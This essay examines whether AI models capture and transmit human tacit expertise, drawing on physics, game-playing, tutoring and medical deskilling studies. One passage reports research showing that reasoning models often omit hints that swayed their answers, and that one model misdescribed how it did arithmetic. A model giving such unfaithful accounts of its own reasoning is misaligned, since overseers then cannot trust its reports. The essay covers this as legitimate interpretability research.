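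In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on known gravitational forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that had been given the true state.

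The result also held in easier versions of the test, with two bodies of similar mass and with some known values from each path. Results were similar for the board game Othello. Networks trained on the game nearly always proposed legal moves, but when one was fine-tuned to report the board, it often got pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. It had kept as much of the position as it needed for its original task. Training on game records still helped with another task. A transformer with that training could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without it.

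Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, object that Vafa and colleagues' experiment made Newton's law needlessly hard to find. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the model started training with no information that, for example, bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found only a rough map of space inside the trained model, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

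A smaller model used ordinary coordinates instead. Its errors compounded so fast that it often predicted the planet would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding moderate random noise to the past positions during training made the model much more stable, because it learned to continue from slightly wrong positions.

When the model received 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force only roughly, but when it received just two, it encoded the force almost exactly. The longer history gave better predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen Kepler's method over Newton's.

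This weakens any claim that transformers cannot learn such laws, but it doesn't show that accurate prediction leads to them. The researchers limited the model to two positions because they already knew Newton's laws need no more. They also looked for the force inside the model and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so a model could pass this check without being able to use the force on a new task.

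The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* raises another objection, that this model should not be called a "foundation model" because the term should refer to large models with broad training and many uses. Vafa and colleagues did try three 2025 language models on a smaller force test, and most of the predictions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so that result is weak evidence about today's models.

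The orbit model suggests that a high score may not mean a skill has been preserved. A model trained on an operator's log might likewise continue her usual sequences of actions almost perfectly but have no basis for choosing an action when the plant does something new.

### Collins's two kinds of action

Collins had argued for a different limit on copying long before these experiments. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), he and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished mimeomorphic from polimorphic actions (their spelling). People perform a mimeomorphic action, such as tightening a bolt to a set torque, in much the same way each time. A polimorphic action, such as greeting a colleague, calls for different behaviour depending on the social context. The right greeting depends on how well the two people know each other, whether they have already met that morning and whether one has just had bad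 news.

Collins and Kusch held that a machine can carry out mimeomorphic actions, which people try to do the same way each time, by reproducing the behaviour without understanding it. Polimorphic actions, such as greeting someone, depend on social context. The same greeting can be friendly one day and hurtful the next, and they thought that only someone who takes part in the society can reliably tell which it will be.

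Part of the difficulty is the same as in the pump problem. If the log includes the greeting but not the bad news, the news is an unobserved confounder, and recording it would help. The rest of the difficulty is that collective knowledge keeps changing after the recording stops.

### Scale, richer sensing and learning from outcomes

The usual reply is that more data, better sensors and learning from results will shrink the gap. Language models are the best evidence that more data helps. Given a description of the people involved, a current model will write different condolence notes for a close friend and a client, which is a polimorphic action by Collins's definition. Judging what a senior investor would want to read also depends on a particular community, and Bridgewater's fine-tuned model matched the judgments of the firm's investors about 85% of the time. These examples are hard to reconcile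 with a general claim that machines fail whenever the right action depends on social context.

Robots also cast doubt on the division, because they can fail at mimeomorphic actions, the kind that should be easiest to copy. Picking up a cube and putting it on a target is about as mimeomorphic as an action can be, yet the robot in *LocoPilot* managed it only in the simplest arrangements. How much of the relevant context gets recorded may now matter most. Text is plentiful and often describes the situation it belongs to, while records of touch are scarce.

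More data alone is not always enough, though. The orbit model trained on 20 billion symbols. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the number of bins improved the accuracy of a model's map of space far more than adding data, which brought diminishing gains.

Better sensors address the pump problem directly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tracked players' eyes while they recorded the Atari games, and trained the model to concentrate on the parts of the screen where the player had looked, so the players did not have to explain anything. With the misleading display present, this beat plain cloning in 14 of the 15 games, by 27% on average. In Qbert, the score rose to 5,840, still well short of the 8,646 that plain cloning reached without the display. Gaze also shows only where an expert looked, so it would miss the sounds the pump operator was listening to.

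Learning from outcomes can reveal that a copy has stopped working. If the pump's model received a penalty for each damaged part, the penalties would show that opening the valve in hot hours no longer prevented damage. They might even show that leaving the valve open all the time cost less than any repair, an option the operator had never considered. But if none of the model's readings reflected the knocking, it could not learn from the penalties which hours were dangerous.

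For polimorphic actions, the outcome is usually another person's reaction, which ratings can capture. Collins's argument still partly holds here, because the ratings have to come from members of the community and go out of date as its standards change. A user can sometimes update a model without retraining it, for example by pasting this month's policy into the prompt, but only if somebody has noticed the change and can describe it.

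## Is know-how harder to reach in a model's weights than in a person's head?

A model's weights are in most respects easier to examine than a person's brain. Nobody can read either as instructions, but engineers can copy the weights, run thousands of tests on them and alter them to see what changes. Few practitioners have the access, specialist skill and time to do this, and a model's own explanation of what it does can be as wrong as a person's.

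### Experts' reports of their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often misreport why they did something. In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent preferred the pair on the far right, and only 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often supply a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, instead of recalling the real one.

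Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people are fairly accurate about what they are attending to while they work, and much less accurate when asked afterwards for their reasons. In Polanyi's terms, they can report what is in their focal awareness but not what they rely on. An operator may correctly say that she was watching the pressure gauge and still be wrong about why she reached for the valve. A model should therefore be compared with an expert who can explain part of her skill, sometimes wrongly, and demonstrate the rest.

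### Copying, testing and altering weights

Copying a model takes minutes and gives every copy the same skill, whereas people pass on skill through apprenticeships, and each apprentice learns a slightly different version. These differences can be useful because a second operator may notice what the first one misses, while a fault in a model is present in all its copies.

Being able to copy a model makes testing much easier. Vafa and colleagues could give each of 100 copies of their orbit model a different exercise, starting from the same weights. An engineer can also run thousands of tests that change one reading, hold the others fixed and record how the model's answer changes. A human expert would get tired and remember the earlier cases. But she might also object that a test case could never occur in her plant, or bring up something the engineer hadn't thought to ask about.

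Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, often train a small second model, called a probe, to predict from a network's internal activity whether a known concept applies. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that probes found many human chess concepts in the program, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another chess network, with 270 million weights, that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already named, so the low accuracy may mean that the deeper layers represent the position in a way players have no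 words for.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers can change the network's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a pattern of activity corresponding to Texas as an intermediate step to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. No one can do this in an operator's head, but the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

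### When a model explains itself

Asking a language model a question is much easier than examining its weights, and it can answer at any hour. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that people can learn more easily from superhuman models now that these can explain their reasoning in English. However, the explanation may not describe what happened inside the model.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it had used. The model followed two routes in parallel, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave the explanation anyone would expect. But the researchers could check its answer against its internal activity, whereas Nisbett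 and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not what had influenced any one of them.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can also leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested two such models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But current models may still leave out influences, because training that rewards correct answers does not directly reward an accurate account of how the model found them.

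A model's explanation of how it does a task can be wrong and still teach the task. A pupil who learns to carry the 1 will add correctly, even if the model adds another way. But someone who wants to know whether a melanoma system is responding to the mole or to the pen marks beside it needs an accurate explanation, and has to test the system to get one.

### Tutoring steps drawn from experts' replies

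A language model can also describe someone else's skill. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could work out from expert tutors' replies what the tutors had not managed to put into words.

The researchers used an existing collection of 700 online maths lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and expert teachers had later written the replies they would have given. In one excerpt, a pupil says that Mike has 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice replied that it was a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike eats.

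The collection's creators had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed the interviews into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues used these steps as their benchmark for what experts can articulate. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write three competing versions of the guidance. For the first, it saw no lessons and relied on its training. For the other two, it read 320 excerpts with both the novices' and the experts' replies. It was limited to three steps in one of these versions and free to choose the number in the other, where it wrote eight.

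The researchers recruited people online who had never tutored maths and randomly divided them into five groups. Each participant read any guidance given to their group and three worked examples, then replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts' on the same mistakes, adjusted for differences such as age and education.

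| Guidance | Novices | Gap below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without lessons | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written from lessons, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Written from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written from lessons, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight steps drawn from the lessons scored about the same as the experts, and 0.52 points closer to them than novices with the steps from the interviews. The estimate for the first group could be off by 0.7 points either way, so the study doesn't establish that they equalled the experts. There is stronger evidence that the steps from the lessons worked better than those from the interviews.

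Most of that advantage was in how caring the replies were. Under the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the pupil's effort and ends with encouragement, and about 60% of the replies from this group opened with something like "Great job". The difference in usefulness between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. The experts had also mentioned encouragement in their interviews, but the resulting framework lists it as one of many strategies. So the model may mostly have found a better way to present something the experts had already said, rather than a hidden skill. A human editor who had read the 320 excerpts might have done the same, but the study did not include one.

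A related test supports this reading. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general advice from a college's website for tutors raised its overall score about as much as the eight steps did. The eight steps scored higher on usefulness, by 0.4 points against one set of general tips and 0.6 against another, so the lessons yielded something specific to teaching maths. This benefit showed up when the model applied the steps, but not clearly when the novices did.

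Using a model, GPT-4o, to score the replies is a weakness, especially because it also generated the guidance. Cho and colleagues compared its rankings of replies with those of eight people with tutoring experience, and the two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was weaker on usefulness (0.54) than on caring (0.79). Scores from a different company's model showed the same pattern. The group without guidance may also have contained more careless participants, because the researchers removed people who couldn't recall which steps they had seen, and this group had no steps to recall. Participants answered five recorded mistakes in one short session and never met a pupil, and the study didn't measure whether children learned anything.

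GPT-4o drew the eight steps from transcripts in its prompt, so they show that a model can put know-how from records into words, not that anyone extracted it from weights. The version written without lessons is a closer test of what the weights contain, and novices who used it did about as well as those who used the steps from the expert interviews. A general model may therefore be as useful to a beginner as interviews with four experts when the subject is as widely discussed as teaching arithmetic, but its training text is unlikely to include the quirks of a particular furnace.

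### Taking chess concepts out of AlphaZero

The AlphaZero study extracted know-how from inside a network. Its journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), explains how the researchers found the patterns they taught to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred in a given position with ones it had rejected. At each step, the units in a layer of the network produce a list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, with one number per unit, such that multiplying v and z unit by unit and adding the results gives a higher score along the preferred continuation than along the rejected ones. Suppose a layer had three units, with activity (5, 2, 1) on the preferred continuation and (1,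 2, 1) on the rejected one. Then v = (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 5 and 1, and picks out the first unit, the only one whose activity differs. Many lists would score the preferred continuation higher, so the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. Each list chosen this way is a candidate concept, meaning something AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the condition finds things a plan avoids.

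To select the candidates that were useful for teaching, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training improved the weaker version more than training on random positions did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The next stage removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that the researchers could reconstruct more accurately from activity in AlphaZero's own games than from activity in grandmasters' games. About 17 of every thousand candidates survived both stages.

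The four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried puzzles on 13 of the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they did better on 8, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions could have tested this, as it did for the weaker network, but few players at this level are available to recruit.

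The grandmasters received no explanation in words. They were taught as an apprentice is, by attempting a problem and then seeing what the master would have done. In one position, most players would use White's queen and rooks to attack the exposed black king, but AlphaZero slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. If the grandmasters did acquire the concepts, the know-how passed from the model's weights to people without first being put into a readable form.

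### What Go professionals learned

Professional Go players have been learning from programs on a far larger scale, without examining the programs' weights. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. AlphaGo, an earlier program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became available to the public the following year. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one such program, KataGo, to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move's estimated chance of winning with that of the program's best move. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

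The players seem to have learned something more general than the programs' moves, because memorisation alone can't explain why they improved in positions that nobody had studied. Their moves 21 to 50 improved, although by then 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before. The roughly 60% of their moves that differed from the program's choice also improved, as did their replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.

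Timing is weak evidence that the programs caused the improvement, since other things also changed after 2016, but a comparison within the profession helps. According to a review, *Computers and chess masters*, players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may also have reduced the soldiers' practice. Overall, the review reports, the quality of individual moves improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained more. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found the greatest improvement early in the game, where uncertainty is highest.

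In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied style instead of quality by measuring how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one affects the others. Since 2016, professionals have kept more of these dependencies open than their predecessors did, which brings their games closer to those of the programs. But the increase began around 2008, when programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it. More dependence doesn't in itself indicate skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games.

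Learning from programs has also made players more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, tracked the standard sequences that open play in each corner of the board. The four most common made up 8–13% of the total before 2017 and as much as 37% afterwards. A sequence that had almost never appeared before became the most popular, reaching 18.7%. The best players changed the most. Choi and colleagues attribute this to how little the programs explain. A program gives the odds of winning after each move but no reasons, so a player needs considerable skill to work out why one move is better and how to follow it up.

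In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found only a modest, short-lived disturbance in 118,348 games played since 1600. The study's main measures use just the first two moves, which leave less room for a new idea to show than a whole corner sequence does.

Go and chess are favourable cases for getting know-how out of a model, because a player can set up any position on a screen, try a move and get an evaluation in seconds, and the rules define exactly what winning means. A nurse who disagrees with a model can't treat the same patient both ways and compare the results.

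### Who gets to look

How much people can learn from a model often depends on their access to it. The soldiers who missed out needed only permission to use the programs. Whoever holds the weights can copy, probe and alter them, as Google DeepMind's researchers could with AlphaZero. Bridgewater's team could train Qwen3-235B because its weights were free to download. A customer who rents a model over the internet can usually only send it questions, and the supplier can limit these or withdraw the service. An operator whose logs trained a plant's controller may have no way even to test what it would do in a hypothetical case.

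Having access to a model's weights doesn't make them intelligible to practitioners. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that somebody can explain technically from one that a particular person can understand. Most explanation tools suit developers better than doctors or insurance agents. Practitioners can sometimes learn from a model without seeing its weights. In an earlier study the paper describes, radiologists who disagreed with a model went back to the scan to look for what the model might have picked up. They learned from some of these disagreements, but only because they could read scans themselves.

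Someone also has to pay to extract the know-how. The AlphaZero project needed a research laboratory, a method that discarded nearly everything it found, and many hours of top grandmasters' time to teach 13 concepts in a game with perfect records. A company whose controller already runs the dryer well has little commercial reason to find out how. Cho and colleagues' method costs far less, since it needs only a prompt and some records of experts at work, but a company may delete those records once the model is trained.

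Weights can outlast the practitioners and the company that trained the model, but their owner decides who can use them. An expert who changes employers takes her know-how with her, and a former colleague can still call her. If a company sells its model or shuts it down, its users may lose access the same day, including the people whose work it learned from.

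## Do practitioners lose the skill once a model has it?

Losing access to a model does more harm if its users can no longer do the work themselves. People can lose a skill after handing the work to a machine, but how much they lose seems to depend on how completely they hand it over. Accountants who left a task to software for years could not do it when their firm withdrew the software. Studies have produced conflicting results for doctors who used an AI tool for part of their work. Newcomers may never acquire the skill in the first place.

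### Decay and never learning

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes the decline of a skill through disuse from "never-skilling", the failure to develop a skill that should have formed.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes skill loss as a loop that starts with trust. When a system works reliably, people pay less attention to what it is doing, stop keeping their own knowledge up to date and check its results less carefully. Their skill fades, which gives them more reason to rely on the system. Because the results stay good, workers and their managers may not notice the loss.

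Newcomers may never learn the skill in the first place. They used to learn by doing the routine parts of a job beside someone experienced, and machines often take over those parts first. With a good tool, a beginner can also turn in work that looks expert. Tsim and colleagues mention a trainee doctor who handed in a flawless AI-written patient note but struggled to explain the reasoning in it. Unlike an out-of-practice expert, who still remembers what the task involves, someone who never learned it may not know that a step is missing.

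### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas. These are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

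Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

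Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%). The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected.

However, the number of examinations in the study also rose, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work might explain the result. Busy doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent doing so. In the specialist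 commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) regards that as an important gap.

The later group of patients was also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but included more men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust fully for the reason for the examination, because they didn't know it for more than a third of the patients. The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it was initially highest. Some of those initial rates may have been high by chance and would have fallen anyway.

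One comparison within the study makes lost skill a less convincing explanation. In the same later months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the tool switched on, also below the original 28.4%. That difference is within the margin of error. But a review of 44 trials, cited by Zhou, found that such tools raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, so doctors who had merely become worse at unaided searching should have done better with help. A change in patients or pace would have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have overstated the tools' benefit by comparing them with doctors whose unaided performance the tools had already harmed.

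Even if the tool did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. They still performed nearly half their examinations without it, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to help become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a polyp detector was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse in attention harms a patient as much as a lost skill does, but it may be quicker to reverse.

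### Taking the tool away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a similar tool, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory test.

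| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After they lost access, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, so the trial detected no lasting harm or learning. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often than before and three found them more often.

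Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm in the Polish study may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the tool. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss, since its margin of error includes a fall in the experienced doctors' rate to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and their third phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

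A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection held steady over three years of using such a tool. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of experience could also mask a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses. Of its nine main studies, only the Polish one measured unaided skill after exposure to AI, and the review rates that study's finding as a signal that needs further testing.

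### An accounting firm without its software

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies kept examining patients themselves, but the accountants interviewed for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) had handed a whole task over to specialised software. Their employer, a Finnish company with almost 1,000 staff, used it to track how equipment and other long-lived assets lose value. This is difficult in Finland because a company may record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another in its tax return. If nobody reconciles the two, the differences build up over the years and become hard to trace.

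The software did the reconciling and filled in the tax forms. It also had a built-in guide to the logic behind its calculations, which the accountants rarely opened. They attended training on changes in tax law but paid little attention, because they knew the software's makers would include the changes in the next version.

In 2015 the company replaced the software with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people. One accountant found she had lost the skill, and a colleague who had joined after the software arrived had never had it. When the company asked what the new system should do, they couldn't give a full answer because they didn't know everything the old one had done. The company turned down the function that allocated depreciation differences, which it took to be a "luxury feature". The accountants discovered that it was missing only when the balance sheet didn't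 match, and by then nobody had made the allocations for two years.

The practitioners slowly recovered the skill. They copied the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet, compared their own calculations with the software's past results and wrote manuals for one another. The company sent them on courses and paid the software's makers for advice on the hardest cases. So people outside the firm still had the know-how and could explain it.

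The case shows how a loss can stay hidden for years, but it is only one case. Only three interviewees had used both systems, and the researchers had to rely on interviewees' memories because nobody had tested their skill beforehand. The software was also an ordinary program that applied tax rules rather than a learned model. A learned model would leave past results to compare with, but would not come with a written guide to its logic.

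### What call-centre staff kept

People who work with a model can also learn from it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was a language model trained further on the company's past chats. The training data included whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the agent was a top performer, so that the model could favour the kinds of reply that worked. Agents saw its suggestions as they typed and could use, edit or ignore them.

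On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The newest and least skilled gained about twice as much, and the quality of their work improved. Their messages also became more like those of strong agents. With the assistant, agents two months into the job performed about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best and most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

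The assistant sometimes failed without warning, which let the economists see how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents still handled chats faster than they had before they first used the assistant. The improvement was larger after longer use and among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that agents had learned from the assistant, because those who had only copied its suggestions would have slowed to their old pace.

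These agents had kept practising on every chat, because they still read the customer's problem, judged the suggestion and sent the reply. The advice was also easy to reuse. A good question for diagnosing a login problem will help with the next customer, while a box around a polyp shows only where to look in one patient. That may be why the Norwegian trainees showed no clear lasting gain. The outages are weaker evidence about the top performers whose skill the model had captured. Those agents had little to learn from the model, and any decay in their skill might take longer to appear than the months the study covered.

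### How automation can weaken apprenticeship

If newcomers can learn from an AI model, automation may spread skill. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) instead assumes that they can learn only from people, so it matters whom they work with. In the paper's economic model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts.

Novices in the model are all alike and have no savings. Experts differ in skill. An outsider can see how skilled an expert is, but the only way to learn the skill is to work for her. Each expert employs several novices. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as her in the next period. Machines do some of the routine work better than novices, and novices do the rest.

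An example much simpler than Ide's shows the mechanism. Suppose there are three experts, with skill levels of 10, 6 and 4, and six novices. Every project needs one expert and three novices. The two best experts hire all six novices, and the third cannot afford to operate. The next generation has three people at level 10 and three at level 6, an average of 8.

Now a machine takes over a third of the novices' work, so a project needs only two of them. The best two experts each let one go, and the third expert hires both. Three projects run instead of two, so output rises, and all six novices still have jobs. But the next generation has two people at each of levels 10, 6 and 4, so its average falls to about 6.7. It also has fewer top experts to train the generation after it. Growth can therefore slow even when entry-level employment does not fall.

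Ide assumes that displaced novices cannot borrow to pay for staying with the best experts, because a lender cannot verify or repossess tacit knowledge. The novices can offer only their labour, which the machine has made less valuable. They can offer to work for less, but wages cannot go below zero, and the best experts already have more applicants than places.

The result reverses if the machine saves enough of the experts' time. If the best expert in the example can now supervise two projects, she trains four novices and the second expert trains two, which raises the average to about 8.7. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first outcome better, perhaps because current tools save experts little supervision time.

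Ide's least realistic assumption is that a novice absorbs all of her mentor's skill and learns from no one and nothing else. The call-centre agents learned some of their best colleagues' methods from a model, without sitting beside them. Go professionals improved by studying programs, though they were already experts. But a surgical trainee cannot learn the feel of tissue from text suggestions, and the assumption fits better the more a job resembles hers. Ide also assumes at first that all routine work brings a novice close to the expert's know-how, then relaxes this in an extension where novices learn nothing from some tasks.

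### Are firms training fewer people?

Ide cites several studies from 2024 to 2026 in which junior workers' employment did worse than that of older colleagues in the occupations most exposed to AI. That is consistent with machines displacing novices, but employment figures don't show who is learning from whom. The model predicts that novices will move to less skilled mentors. So far the only support for this is anecdotal reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

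In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) presented recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms with hypothetical automation scenarios covering over 100 occupations. The firms planned to cut training positions, and they planned deeper cuts when the scenario automated a larger share of the tasks or did so sooner. Large firms and firms in routine and AI-exposed occupations planned larger cuts.

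The experiment also separated two reasons for cutting training. A firm may need fewer specialists in future, or it may still need them but stop training them. The second reason, which Gschwendt and Schilter call erosion of the training pipeline, accounted for less than a third of the average cut, though its share was substantially larger in scenarios where a high proportion of tasks was automated. It is the more worrying reason because a firm that stops training may be counting on others to supply its specialists, which cannot work if most firms do the same. With fewer experts, future models would also have fewer new examples to learn from.

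These are plans for imagined situations, and recruiters may act differently when a real vacancy stays empty. The experiment is good evidence that the prospect of automation makes firms less willing to train, but it doesn't measure how many trainees they have turned away.

### When new skills replace old ones

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people have always dropped skills that tools made obsolete, such as handwriting after the keyboard and manual gear changes after the automatic gearbox. Maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that someone could spend on a more useful one. Workers may also welcome the change. The Finnish accountants enjoyed their jobs more with the software, and one was unhappy that manual depreciation work now filled most of her day. Their manager valued the know-how they had regained but still favoured automation because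 profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin.

This reply is convincing when nobody will have to do the old task again, judge its results or answer for its mistakes. Few people need good handwriting to check typed text, for example. The reply fails for depreciation, because the law can hold accountants responsible for tax reports that software prepared. The manager saw the danger of staff no longer asking whether a number makes sense. The reply also fails for a doctor who sometimes works without the tool, and for a pilot who must take over when the autopilot stops working.

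To check a model's diagnosis, a doctor has to know what a correct one looks like, and doctors have mostly learned that by making diagnoses. Checking a model's output, which supporters of automation often name as a new skill, therefore depends on the old one. An experienced doctor can move into a checking role with her old skill largely intact, but her successor needs another way to acquire it, such as regular practice on cases with the tool switched off.

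Earlier research on office systems, reviewed by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, suggests that knowing the software can make up for lost knowledge of the task. This works only while people have the software. When the Finnish company withdrew its software, the accountants still knew which figures to type into it, but that didn't help them calculate depreciation by hand.

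## Can AI programmes save what retiring experts know?

AI programmes can save much of what retiring experts can explain when asked the right questions, and make it easier to find. There is little evidence so far that they save the knowledge experts can't put into words. The Finnish accountants could buy advice from the makers of their old software, but a plant whose last specialist has retired may have nobody to ask.

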